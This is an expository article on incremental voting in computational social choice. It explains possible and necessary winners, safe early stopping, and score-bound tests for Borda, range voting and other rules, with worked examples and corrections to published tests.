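# Possible and Necessary Winners in Incremental Voting: When a Vote Can Stop Before Every Ranking Is Complete

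## Voting with incomplete rankings

In incremental voting, the person or program running the election, called the voting centre, questions voters a little at a time instead of collecting complete ballots at the start. After each answer, the centre can work out which candidates might still win and whether one of them is already certain to. Once a candidate is certain to win, the centre can stop asking questions and declare the winner. Researchers in computational social choice, a field between voting theory and computer science, have studied incremental voting since the early 2000s.

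Suppose twenty colleagues have to pick one of fifty possible times for a meeting. If each of them ranked all fifty, the centre could apply any of the usual voting rules. But any method of ranking fifty items by comparing two at a time needs at least 215 comparisons in the worst case, so the group might have to make over 4,000 to settle one meeting. Dery, in *Preference Elicitation for Group Decisions Using Voting Theory*, uses a scheduling program as one example and calls it impractical to expect voters to give their preferences on every option when there may be hundreds.

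Complete rankings have drawbacks besides the effort they take. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Vote Elicitation*, pointed to communication overhead, such as network traffic or a trip to the polling station, and to privacy. A ranking of fifty meeting times can reveal a good deal about someone's school runs and medical appointments. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, accept that full rankings may be reasonable in a political election but doubt that they are in frequent, low-stakes decisions such as scheduling. They also think the burden of ranking partly explains why so many places have voters name a single favourite.

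Rankings can also be missing because some people haven't answered yet. In a date-finding poll, replies come in over days, and everyone who has replied keeps slots free in the meantime. Lang observes in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* that if the centre can tell early which dates might still win, voters can release the others.

### Possible and necessary winners

During the vote, the centre has a partial ranking for each voter, which gives the order of some pairs of candidates but not yet of others. Because rankings are transitive, the centre can infer the order of some pairs without asking. For example, a voter who ranks Monday above Tuesday and Tuesday above Friday must also rank Monday above Friday. A complete profile contains every voter's full ranking of the candidates, and a completion is a complete profile that agrees with every answer so far.

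Konczak and Lang introduced the two central definitions in 2005, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*. A possible winner wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner wins in every completion. Let R be the answers so far and F(T) the set of candidates who win in the complete profile T. The possible winners PW(R) are the union of the sets F(T) over all completions T of R, and the necessary winners NW(R) are the intersection of those sets.

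F(T) is a set because elections can end in ties. In *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, Xia and Conitzer (2011) therefore distinguish a unique winner, who wins alone, from a co-winner, who may share first place. The possible and necessary winners can differ between the two definitions.

In an example from Lang's survey, three voters choose among a, b and c by plurality, the rule under which the candidate with the most first places wins. Voter 1 has said only that a is her favourite. Voter 2 has said only that she prefers b to a. Voter 3 has given a full ranking, c then a then b. Two rankings fit voter 1's statement and three fit voter 2's, so there are six possible completions. The last column shows the winner if the group has agreed to break ties in the order b, a, c.

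| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | First places for a, b, c | Plurality winners | Winner after tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | b a c | c a b | 1, 1, 1 | a, b, c | b |
| a b c | b c a | c a b | 1, 1, 1 | a, b, c | b |
| a b c | c b a | c a b | 1, 0, 2 | c | c |
| a c b | b a c | c a b | 1, 1, 1 | a, b, c | b |
| a c b | b c a | c a b | 1, 1, 1 | a, b, c | b |
| a c b | c b a | c a b | 1, 0, 2 | c | c |

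All three candidates are possible co-winners, and c is a necessary co-winner because c is first or tied for first in every row. If winning means winning alone, c is the only possible winner and there is no necessary winner. With the tie-break, b and c are possible winners and there is still no necessary winner. Voter 1's order of b and c makes no difference anywhere in the table, so the centre has no reason to ask her about it.

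### What new answers do to the two sets

Each new answer rules out some completions and never adds any. The union of fewer sets can only be the same or smaller, and the intersection of fewer sets can only be the same or larger. So as answers arrive the set of possible winners can only shrink and the set of necessary winners can only grow. (Konczak and Lang's paper has the second inclusion printed the wrong way round, but it follows from their own definitions.)

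In the example, suppose the centre now asks voter 2 whether she prefers b or c. If she says b, then b is her favourite and all four remaining completions are three-way ties, so the necessary co-winners grow from c alone to a, b and c. If she says c, her ranking must be c, b, a, and c wins outright in both remaining completions, so the possible co-winners shrink to c. Either way, the centre knows the result after one question, although it still hasn't learned voter 1's second choice.

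At the start of a vote, when the centre knows nothing about the voters' rankings, every candidate is usually a possible winner and none is a necessary winner under an ordinary rule. A complete profile has only one completion, itself, so its possible and necessary winners are the same. In between, every necessary winner is also a possible winner, and there is always at least one possible winner, though there may be no necessary winner.

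This behaviour depends on voters not taking back their answers and on the centre knowing from the beginning who all the voters are. If voters can change their answers or join later, a candidate who looked certain to win may lose.

### When stopping is safe

Konczak and Lang showed that every completion of the rankings gives the same set of winners, so that no more questions are needed, exactly when the possible winners and the necessary winners coincide. For any completion T, the set of winners F(T) contains every necessary winner and only possible winners, so if those two sets are equal, F(T) is the same for every T. Conversely, if F(T) is the same for every T, then the union of these sets, which is the set of possible winners, equals their intersection, which is the set of necessary winners. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) uses the same condition,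 which requires the answers to determine the whole set of winners.

With a tie-break agreed in advance, every completion has exactly one winner. If x is a necessary winner, x wins in every completion, so there is no other possible winner. The centre can therefore stop as soon as a necessary winner exists and announce the same result as it would after collecting every ranking in full, which is exact stopping. Xia and Conitzer accordingly treat the question of whether the centre may stop as the necessary-winner problem, and Lang calls the existence of a necessary winner a "safe stopping criterion".

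Without a tie-break, whether a necessary co-winner is enough to stop the vote depends on what the group wants. It is enough if any candidate in joint first place will do, but not if the group wants the full list of tied candidates or intends to break ties afterwards. In the example, c was a necessary co-winner from the outset, but if the centre had stopped there and declared c the winner, the result would have been wrong under the b, a, c tie-break whenever voter 2's favourite turned out to be b.

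Lang warns that removing candidates from the ballot once they can no longer win can change the result. A meeting time with three first places out of twenty may have no chance left, but if the centre deletes it, those three votes pass to other times and may put a different one in the lead. The centre can instead stop treating such a time as a contender but keep counting the votes for it.

### The voting rules and the work of counting them

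The natural baseline for measuring the saving from early stopping is a count of complete ballots. The table lists the most important rules in this literature, the winner under each, and the work of counting n ballots over m candidates. The last column gives the figures for the twenty colleagues and fifty times.

| Rule | Who wins | Counting a complete profile | 20 voters, 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
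| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | Read one name per ballot | 20 names |
| Veto | The candidate with the fewest last places | Read one name per ballot | 20 names |
| k-approval | The candidate who appears most often among voters' top k | Read k names per ballot | 20 × k names |
| Borda | The highest total, with m−1 points for a first place, m−2 for a second, down to 0 | Add up n × m scores | 1,000 scores |
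| Range voting | The highest total of the scores that voters give on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 | Add up n × m scores | 1,000 scores |
| Copeland | The most points, with one for each rival a candidate beats head to head and half for a draw | Compare every pair of candidates on every ballot | 24,500 comparisons |
| Maximin | The candidate whose weakest head-to-head support is highest | The same comparisons, then each candidate's minimum | 24,500 comparisons |
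| Bucklin | The candidate who needs the smallest k for more than half the voters to have it in their top k | Read the ballots one rank deeper at a time until someone passes half | At most 1,000 names |
| Single transferable vote (STV) | The last candidate left after the one with the fewest first places drops out in each round | Recount the top surviving name on each ballot, for up to m−1 rounds | At most 980 top names |

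Plurality, veto, k-approval and Borda are positional scoring rules, in which a candidate earns a fixed number of points for each position. Plurality is k-approval with k = 1, and veto is k-approval with k = m−1. Range voting differs from the other rules in the table because its ballots are ratings. A voter can give two candidates the same score, which Borda does not allow, and a completion fills in missing scores instead of missing comparisons. The definitions of possible and necessary winner are the same.

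Some of these rules have more than one version. Conitzer and Sandholm score Copeland with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which rescales the version in the table and always picks the same winner. Some versions of Bucklin separate candidates with the same k by how many voters have them in their top k. In STV, two candidates may tie for last place in a round, and the count stays as simple as described in the table only if the centre has a fixed order for choosing which one to eliminate.

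A computer can do even the 24,500 comparisons for Copeland in a fraction of a second, so nearly all the effort in ordinary voting goes into getting the rankings from people. Incremental voting reduces that effort but adds computation, because the centre has to reason about incomplete ballots after every answer.

### Ways of asking

Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish two kinds of questioning. In whole-ballot questioning, which they call coarse elicitation, the centre asks a voter for the entire ranking or for nothing, so the savings come from voters it never has to contact. Suppose that fourteen of the twenty colleagues have sent in full rankings under plurality, and that one time has ten first places while no other has more than three. The six outstanding ballots could bring a rival to at most nine, so the leader is a necessary winner and the centre doesn't need to contact the remaining six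 voters. If the leader had only nine first places, a rival could still tie with it, so the leader would be a necessary co-winner but not a necessary unique winner.

With piecemeal questioning (fine elicitation), the centre may ask a voter for part of a ranking and ask for more later. It might ask for a favourite, a choice between two candidates, or a score under range voting. One common form is the top-t ballot, on which the voter names only their first t choices, in order. The centre can collect these from everyone and raise t by one each round until a necessary winner appears.

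Conitzer and Sandholm model either kind of questioning as a tree. Each branching point specifies a voter and a question, each branch is a possible answer, and each path ends once the answers settle the election. The centre's next question can therefore depend on all earlier answers from all voters. Their definition allows some strange questions, such as whether a voter either ranks a first or prefers b to c. A "yes" does not put any particular pair in order, so a partial ranking cannot record it. Lu and Boutilier point out that even a natural question like "which candidate do you rank seventh?" has this problem, unless the centre works through the positions in order from the top or the bottom. Partial rankings can always record choices between two candidates and top-t ballots.

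### Voters who have no opinion

So far, a gap in a ranking has meant a preference the centre has yet to learn, but a voter may also have no view on how two options compare. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, describe a person who prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends, but has no view on the New York Times against Gmail because the two do different jobs. A centre that relied on transitivity would wrongly infer that she prefers the New York Times to Gmail.

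Konczak and Lang distinguish epistemic incompleteness, where the voter has a full ranking that the centre only partly knows, from intrinsic incompleteness, where the voter declines to compare some candidates. They considered other ways of handling gaps, such as choosing one plausible completion or rewriting the rule to accept incomplete ballots. They judged that looking at all completions suits the epistemic case better, which is the case that matters for stopping early. If the missing comparisons don't exist, there is no complete profile to match, so "the same result as the full rankings" has no clear meaning.

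### Easy and hard questions

A voter who has said nothing about fifty meeting times could hold any of about 3 × 10^64 rankings, so the centre can't find the possible and necessary winners by listing every completion. There is a known shortcut in some cases, such as the fourteen plurality ballots above, but not in others.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class NP contains the problems in which a "yes" is easy to check. "Could Tuesday at ten still win?" is one of these, because a single completion in which it wins proves the point, and anyone can count that completion. The class coNP contains the problems in which a "no" is easy to check. "Is Tuesday at ten certain to win?" belongs there, since a single completion in which it loses is enough to refute it. Konczak and Lang noted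 that this holds for every voting rule with a fast count. (They also proposed a fast test for scoring rules, which contained an error that Xia and Conitzer later corrected.)

An answer that is easy to check may still be hard to find. A problem is NP-complete if it is among the hardest in NP, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. CoNP-complete means the same within coNP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any such problem or proved that none exists. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. The label also depends on how the problem is phrased. Asking whether a candidate is certain to win is a coNP question, but Conitzer and Sandholm ask whether the remaining votes could stop the candidate from winning, which is an NP question.

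Hardness in this sense concerns what happens as elections grow, and for possible and necessary winners the number of candidates is mainly what matters. Xia and Conitzer note that if the number of candidates is fixed and all votes count equally, both problems have fast algorithms under any voting rule whose winner can be computed quickly. Three candidates allow only six rankings, and for most purposes the centre needs to consider how many voters might hold each one, but the same guarantee is useless in practice with fifty meeting times.

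## A round-by-round protocol that ends with the right winner

The centre can manage fifty meeting times if it asks only one kind of question. In *Practical voting rules with partial information*, Kalech, Kraus and colleagues (2010) proposed a protocol in which the centre repeatedly asks every voter for their next favourite. After t rounds, it has each voter's top t choices in order, so it can test for a necessary winner by adding up points instead of checking every possible way to complete the rankings.

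Kalech and colleagues had meeting schedulers in mind. People arranging a meeting rarely rank every slot in the month. They suggest a few and add more if those don't suit the others. Voters in the protocol likewise submit a few preferences at a time, and the centre still finds the winner that full rankings would have produced.

Each round has four steps:

1. Every voter names their favourite among the candidates they haven't named yet. Under range voting they also send its score.
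2. The centre updates the score bounds, which are the lowest and highest totals each candidate can still reach.
3. The centre drops every candidate whose maximum is below some other candidate's minimum.
4. If one candidate's minimum is above every other candidate's maximum, the centre declares it the winner. Otherwise it starts another round.

A dropped candidate stays on the ballots. Under Borda, voters must still name it when they reach it, because it takes up a place in their ranking.

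### Score bounds under Borda

Once a voter has named a candidate, that candidate's Borda points from the voter are final. If there are m candidates, any candidate the voter hasn't named after t rounds must take one of the remaining m−t places, so it gets between 0 points (if it comes last) and m−t−1 points (if it comes next).

A candidate's minimum is therefore the points it has so far, and its maximum is that total plus m−t−1 points for each voter who hasn't named it. Suppose that after ten rounds of the fifty-slot vote, eight of the twenty colleagues have named Tuesday at ten, and its minimum is 350 points. Its maximum is then 350 + 12 × 39 = 818.

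Kalech and colleagues work through an election with three voters and four candidates. The voters' full rankings, which the centre doesn't know at the start, are:

- Voter 1: c3, c2, c1, c4
- Voter 2: c2, c4, c3, c1
- Voter 3: c1, c2, c3, c4

| Candidate | Bounds after round 1 | Bounds after round 2 | Score with full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| c2 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 7 |
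| c3 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| c4 | 0 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 2 |

In round one the voters name c3, c2 and c1. Each of these candidates has 3 points from one voter and could get up to 2 from each of the others. In round two the voters name c2, c4 and c2. All three voters have now named c2, so its score is final at 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. c1 and c3 can each reach at most 5, with 3 points from one voter and 1 from each of the others. The centre can therefore declare c2 the winner after six answers. Full rankings would have taken nine, since a voter's third answer also determines fourth place.

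The quickest Borda election takes one round, when everyone has the same favourite. At the other extreme, Kalech and colleagues give four ballots over five candidates for which the centre needs every round:

- Voter 1: c1, c5, c3, c4, c2
- Voter 2: c4, c1, c3, c2, c5
- Voter 3: c2, c5, c4, c3, c1
- Voter 4: c2, c3, c5, c4, c1

After three rounds the highest minimum score is 8, and every candidate can still reach at least 8, so the centre hasn't been able to drop anyone. Even c1, which finishes last with 7 points, could at that stage still tie for first with 9 points. In experiments with simulated voters and real film ratings, the average saving was 35%.

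### Score bounds under range voting

In range voting, a voter's answers limit a candidate's score but don't fix its place. Voters send their scores from the highest down, so a candidate that a voter hasn't named can get at most the last score that voter sent and at least the lowest score on the scale.

In another example from Kalech and colleagues, voters score c1, c2, c3 and c4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Voter 1 gives them 5, 3, 4 and 3, voter 2 gives them 1, 3, 2 and 2, and voter 3 gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

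| Candidate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 10 to 12 | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 | 10 |
| c2 | 5 to 12 | 7 to 10 | 7 to 9 | 9 |
| c3 | 3 to 12 | 6 to 9 | 8 | 8 |
| c4 | 3 to 12 | 4 to 9 | 6 to 7 | 6 |

(The original paper prints 7 as the minimum for both c3 and c4 after round two. The correct figures are 6 and 4, and the winner is the same.)

In round one, voter 1 sends a score of 5 for c1, voter 3 sends 4 for c1, and voter 2 sends 3 for c2. Voter 2 could still give c1 anything from 1 to 3, so c1's total will be between 10 and 12. After round two, the centre can drop c3 and c4, but c2 could still reach 10 and tie with c1, so the centre asks for another round. Voter 1 then sends 3 for c4, which means she can give c2 at most 3 instead of 4. This lowers c2's maximum to 9, below c1's minimum of 10, so c1 wins after the voters have sent nine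 of the twelve scores.

Kalech and colleagues chose to study Borda and range voting together partly because the two rules require the centre to know different things. The centre needs the number of candidates to work out Borda points. It doesn't need that number under range voting, so it could start a vote in which participants suggest meeting times as they go along.

Since the centre may not have a list of candidates, the published test compares only those that at least one voter has named. This is nearly always enough. An unnamed candidate can get from each voter at most the last score that voter sent, and every named candidate's maximum is at least the total of those scores. So if one named rival can't catch the leader, no unnamed candidate can either.

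The exception is when everyone names the same candidate in round one, which leaves no named rival to compare it with. Under Borda that candidate has already won, because each voter gives it m−1 points and any other candidate at most m−2. But in a range vote, three colleagues who all give Tuesday a 5 may go on to give Wednesday a 5 too, so a centre using the published test would declare Tuesday the sole winner when it might only be tied. The centre can avoid this by comparing the leader with the sum of the voters' most recent scores, which is the most a candidate nobody has named can get.

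### Other voting rules

For Copeland and maximin, the centre needs head-to-head results. A voter who has named x but not y prefers x to y, and if the voter has named both, the centre knows their order. The comparison is open only for voters who have named neither. The centre finds x's maximum support against y by counting all these voters as preferring x, and its minimum by counting them all as preferring y.

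Kalech and colleagues apply these rules to the same three rankings as in the Borda example. After round two, the centre knows that two of the three voters prefer c2 to c1, two prefer it to c3, and all three prefer it to c4. c2 therefore has three head-to-head wins under Copeland and a weakest support of two voters under maximin. The table shows the bounds at that point.

| Rule | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
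|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 to 5 | 7 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Copeland | 0 to 2 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Maximin | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bucklin (lower is better) | 3 to 4 | 2 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |

Their version of Copeland gives nothing for a draw. With half a point for a draw the method is the same, and with three voters there are no draws. (Their printed maximin procedure caps a candidate's maximum at the number of candidates. The cap should be the number of voters, or the maximum will come out too low in a large electorate.)

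Bucklin suits the protocol best, because its votes are already counted one rank at a time. Until someone passes half, every candidate has the same bounds. Each could pass half as early as the next round, if all the voters who haven't named it do so then, or as late as the last, if they all rank it at the bottom. So the centre can't drop anyone early, but it can stop as soon as a candidate passes half. This happens by the time each voter has named more than half the candidates, because the average candidate is then on more than half the ballots. With fifty meeting times, the protocol takes at most 26 rounds.

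Under k-approval, the protocol saves very little communication. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* explains why, studying the same round-by-round scheme under the name Level. Before round k, any voter who hasn't named a candidate could still name it next and give it a point. Every candidate's maximum possible score therefore equals the number of voters, and the centre can't drop anyone. In practice the centre reads k names from every voter, as in an ordinary count, so plurality, where k is 1, takes one round.

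Kalech and colleagues also cover cumulative voting, in which each voter divides a fixed number of points among the candidates. A candidate the voter has not yet named can get at most the last score the voter sent or the points the voter has left, whichever is smaller.

### Why the declared winner is the right one

The proof that the centre finds the same winner as it would from full rankings has two steps. In the proof, min(x) and max(x) are the lower and upper bounds on candidate x's score, and score(x) is x's total in the complete profile.

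Each voter who has named x adds the same number of points to both bounds, and it is the number that x really gets from that voter. Each voter who hasn't named x adds the least x could get to min(x) and the most it could get to max(x). Summing over the voters gives, after every round,

min(x) ≤ score(x) ≤ max(x).

Now suppose the centre stops and declares w the winner, because min(w) is greater than max(x) for every rival x. Then

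score(w) ≥ min(w) > max(x) ≥ score(x),

so w has a higher total than any rival in the complete profile and wins alone.

For Copeland and maximin, only the first step changes. If a voter prefers x to y, then at any point that voter has named both, only x, or neither. In all three cases the centre counts the voter as preferring x when it computes max(x), so it never undercounts x's supporters. When it computes min(x), it counts only voters whose answers already put x ahead of y, so it never overcounts them. Under Bucklin, the first candidate named by more than half the voters wins by definition.

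### Why the centre never asks for a round too many

A centre could follow a safe test and still ask unnecessary questions after the result was certain. The test in step 4 compares the worst case for w with the best case for x, and it isn't obvious that both can happen in the same election. If they can't, w might be certain to win even when min(w) is below max(x).

With top-t ballots, there is always a completion in which w has exactly min(w) and x has exactly max(x). If a voter hasn't named x, x goes in the first open place on that ballot. If a voter hasn't named w, w goes in the last open place. When a voter has named neither, there are at least two open places, so x and w never need the same one. The other candidates can fill the remaining places in any order.

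In the first Borda example, take c2 as w and c1 as x after round one. The completed ballots could be c3 > c1 > c4 > c2 for voter 1, c2 > c1 > c3 > c4 for voter 2, and c1 > c3 > c4 > c2 for voter 3. With these ballots, c1 gets its maximum score of 7 and c2 gets its minimum of 3.

So if max(x) is at least min(w), x ties with or beats w in some completion, and w isn't certain to win alone. Together with the proof above, this shows that the test lets the centre declare w the winner after exactly those rounds in which w is a necessary unique winner. For a necessary co-winner, the condition is that min(w) is at least max(x) for every rival x, as Konczak and Lang stated it. *The Art of Calling the Winner* proves the co-winner version for Borda with the same construction.

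The construction also works for Copeland and maximin, because placing x next and w last gives x its best result and w its worst in every head-to-head comparison. But Xia and Conitzer proved that the same test under Copeland is coNP-complete when the partial rankings can have gaps anywhere.

The ballots can differ in length. A voter who has named d candidates gives each unnamed one between 0 and m−d−1 Borda points, regardless of the other ballots. The centre can therefore run the test in the middle of a round, or when one colleague hasn't answered at all.

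### Candidates who stay on the list too long

The centre's list of surviving candidates is less reliable than its stopping test. Suppose three voters have each named two of four candidates under Borda:

- Voter 1: c, a
- Voter 2: b, d
- Voter 3: d, b

| Candidate | Points so far | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 4 |
| b | 5 | 6 |
| c | 3 | 5 |
| d | 5 | 6 |

The highest minimum is 5, so the centre drops a. It keeps c, which could reach 5 if voters 2 and 3 both put it third. But voter 1 still has to put either b or d third, and that candidate will then have 6 points, so c can't win or even tie.

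This happens because the centre compares c with one rival at a time. In one completion c ties with b, and in another it ties with d, but in no completion does it tie with both. Konczak and Lang presented the comparison as an exact test for possible winners under scoring rules, which was part of the error that Xia and Conitzer corrected. *The Art of Calling the Winner* calls the surviving candidates a "superset of possible winners".

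Keeping candidates on the list who can't win doesn't delay stopping. Let w be the candidate with the highest minimum, and suppose some rival x is still on the list. Then max(x) is at least min(w), so by the construction above there is a completion in which x ties with or beats w. The centre therefore can't declare w the winner yet, even if x can't win the election. In the example, c can't win, but if voter 1 puts d third, b and c tie on 5 points and d wins with 6, so the centre was right not to declare b the winner. Once every rival has left the list, w is a necessary winner, so the centre can stop exactly when one candidate remains.

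The extra names matter if the centre uses the list for something else. In a date-finding poll, for example, colleagues would needlessly keep date c free for another round.

Range voting doesn't have this problem, because a voter's score for one candidate doesn't restrict their scores for the others. Voter 1, for example, could give both b and d the lowest score. To check whether x can win, the centre can complete every ballot by giving x the highest score still open to it and every other unnamed candidate the lowest. This completion is always valid and puts every rival at its minimum, so x wins or ties whenever max(x) is at least as high as every rival's minimum. As long as the centre allows for candidates nobody has named, the survivors are exactly the possible co-winners.

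### Ties

If two candidates tie for first place, the centre can never declare either of them the winner under the strict test in step 4, because one candidate's minimum is never above their shared final score and the other's maximum is never below it. Kalech and colleagues have the centre repeat the rounds until only necessary winners are left on the list, but in a tie the ballots are completed without this happening. They also state that the necessary winners at the end are the same as the winners of the complete profile, which under their strict definition is true only if there is no tie. The protocol should therefore also tell the centre to stop when the ballots are complete and announce the tied candidates.

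A tie-break agreed in advance avoids the problem and can reduce the number of questions. The centre can then declare w the winner if min(w) is greater than max(x) for each rival x that comes before w in the tie-break order, and at least equal to max(x) for each rival x that comes after it. After round two of the range-voting example, c1's minimum and c2's maximum were both 10. If c1 had come first in the tie-break order, the centre could have stopped after those six scores instead of collecting all nine.

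Some groups want to know every candidate that tied for first. Suppose twenty colleagues are choosing among twenty times under Borda. Ten rank a first and b second, and the other ten do the reverse. After two rounds a and b have 370 points each, and no other time can get more than 340. Everyone has named both, so the tie is final, but under the strict test the centre would ask for another 17 rounds, or 340 more answers. In *The Art of Calling the Winner* the centre may also stop when every surviving candidate's score is final. Any survivor with a lower score than another would already have dropped out, so those left are all tied for first.

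### Voters the centre can leave alone

Suppose a twenty-first colleague joins, who ranks b last and a second to last. No other time can get more than 359 points after two rounds, so a and b are again the only survivors. The first twenty colleagues have already named both, so their remaining answers can't affect the result. But in the original protocol every voter answers in every round, and the centre learns that a has won by 371 points to 370 only when the newcomer names a in round 19, after 399 answers in total. Asking only the newcomer after round two would have reduced the total to 59.

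*The Art of Calling the Winner* uses an election of this kind to show how wasteful the basic scheme can be, and proposes a simple improvement for scoring rules. After each round, the centre stops asking any voter who has named all the surviving candidates. This can't change the result, because those voters have already settled the survivors' points, and a candidate that has left the list never comes back. (In the printed version the centre continues until all survivors' scores are final, even if only one survivor is left. If it wants only the winner, it can stop at that point.)

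### Answering from the top down

In *Lie on the Fly*, Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues (2019) consider the protocol's main disadvantage to be that voters must work out their preferences in advance. Kalech and colleagues, by contrast, had expected voters to rank candidates only as far as necessary.

A colleague needs 49 pairwise comparisons to name the best of fifty meeting times, because she must consider all of them. If she compares them as a knockout tournament, the second-best time must be one of the six or fewer that lost directly to the winner, so finding it takes at most five more comparisons. A full ranking takes at least 215 in the worst case. The first question therefore takes a lot of work and the next few take little, and she avoids most of the effort of a full ranking if the vote ends early.

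Naamani-Dery and colleagues have the centre ask voters to choose between two candidates at a time, which they consider easier and more accurate than ranking everything. But a voter who has only said that she prefers Monday to Friday and Tuesday to Thursday hasn't named a first choice, and there may be no completion of her ballot that is both best for one candidate and worst for another. If she has said only that she prefers x to y and y to w, one completion can put x first and w last. But if she prefers w to y and y to x, any completion that ranks x high must rank w higher.

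## Testing for a necessary winner when answers arrive in any form

When the centre asks for one comparison at a time, it knows only some of the pairs on each ballot, but it can still bound each candidate's score. A voter's answers, together with whatever follows from them by transitivity, put some candidates above a candidate x and some below it. On that ballot, x's best possible place is just after the candidates known to be above it, and its worst is just before those known to be below it. Adding up the points for those places over all the ballots gives x's maximum and minimum scores.

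Konczak and Lang proposed that, as with top-t ballots, x is a necessary co-winner exactly when its minimum is at least as high as every rival's maximum. Any candidate that passes this test is certain to win or tie, but with scattered answers a candidate can be certain to win and still fail it.

### A winner that the score bounds miss

Suppose three voters choose among a, b, d and e under Borda. Two have given full rankings, and the third has said only that she prefers a to b.

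| Voter | Answers so far | Points for a | Points for b | Points for d | Points for e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ e | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ e | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | a ≻ b | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Total | | 6 to 8 | 5 to 7 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 |

Since a's minimum is 6 and b's maximum is 7, a fails the test. But the first two ballots leave a and b tied at 5 points, and voter 3 prefers a, so a always finishes ahead of b. Neither d nor e can exceed 5 points, so a is the sole winner in all twelve ways voter 3 can complete her ballot.

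Comparing the bounds is misleading because a's minimum of 6 points and b's maximum of 7 come from different completions of voter 3's ballot. She must rank b second for it to reach 7, and then a is first and has 8. She must rank a third for it to fall to 6, and then b is last and has 5.

The error grows with the number of candidates. If a colleague choosing among fifty meeting times has said only that she prefers a to b, she might give a as few as 1 point or b as many as 48. The test combines these two extremes, so it allows for b gaining 47 points on a from her vote, even though she prefers a.

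Konczak and Lang's proof goes wrong at the same point. They correctly argued that a necessary winner x scores at least as much as any rival y in every completion. They then concluded that x's minimum score can't be below y's maximum, which doesn't follow if no single completion produces both. They had seen this problem with maximin and warned about it in a footnote in the same paper, but they overlooked it for scoring rules.

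The test misses a winner in the paper's own Borda example. One group of voters ranks x1 first and x4 last, with x2 and x3 in an unknown order between them. The other group ranks x3 above x2 and x2 above x1, and has not ranked x4. With one voter in each group, x3 wins or ties in all eight possible completions, yet the paper concludes that there is no necessary winner. Candidate x3 fails the test because its minimum score is 3 points and x1's maximum is 4. But x1 gets 4 points only if the second voter puts x4 last, and then x3 also gets at least 4.

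A centre that used the flawed test would never declare the wrong winner, but it might keep asking questions after the result was certain.

### Measuring the lead ballot by ballot

Xia and Conitzer corrected the test by working with the difference between two candidates' scores. To check whether c is certain to win, the centre takes each rival w in turn and finds the smallest lead that c could have over w. Since voters fill in their ballots independently of one another, the centre can find the smallest lead on each ballot separately and add up the results:

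smallest total lead of c over w = sum over voters of the smallest lead of c over w on that voter's ballot.

If this sum is above zero for every rival, c is a necessary unique winner. If it is never below zero, c is a necessary co-winner. The centre can check each rival separately because c isn't certain to win if even one rival catches up in some completion.

If the answers on a ballot don't put c above w, the centre can place w as high as possible and c as low as possible on the same ballot. These placements would conflict only if the answers put some candidate below c and above w, but then they would also put c above w.

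If the voter prefers c to w, the two form a block with any candidates that the answers place between them, with c at the top and w at the bottom. To keep c's lead small, the centre puts every other candidate outside the block. Those that must be above w go above the block, and those that must be below c go below it. The rest can go on either side, so the block can slide up and down the ballot. The centre tries each position and keeps the one where c's lead over w is smallest.

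Suppose one colleague has said that she prefers Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, Friday to Wednesday, and Monday to Thursday. To compare Monday with Wednesday, the centre places Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in a block, with Friday somewhere above it and Thursday somewhere below. With fifty possible times on the ballot, the top of the block can be anywhere from 2nd to 47th place, and Monday leads Wednesday by 2 Borda points in every position. Bounding the two scores separately gives Monday at least 3 points and Wednesday at most 46, which would wrongly suggest that Wednesday could be 43 points ahead.

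The position of the block never matters under Borda, because each place on the ballot is worth one point less than the place above it, but it does matter under other scoring rules. The table shows c's lead over w when the two are next to each other on a ballot with four candidates.

| Points for 1st to 4th place | Block in places 1 and 2 | Places 2 and 3 | Places 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
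| Plurality: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-approval: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Veto: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An uneven rule: 3, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row the smallest lead is in the middle, so the centre can't simply push the block to one end.

For the three voters in the earlier example, the corrected test gives these leads for a:

| Rival | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Smallest total lead |
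|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| e | 3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |

On voter 3's ballot, a and b form a block, and a leads b by 1 point wherever the block goes. She hasn't compared a with d, so the centre puts d in first place and a in third, which leaves a 2 points behind d. It does the same for e. The totals for a against b, d and e are all above zero, so a is a necessary unique winner and the centre can stop.

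### How much work the test takes

If twenty colleagues are choosing among fifty times, checking one time means comparing it with 49 rivals on 20 ballots, or 980 comparisons. Checking all fifty would take 49,000. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020) gives the test as a short program, along with ways to speed it up.

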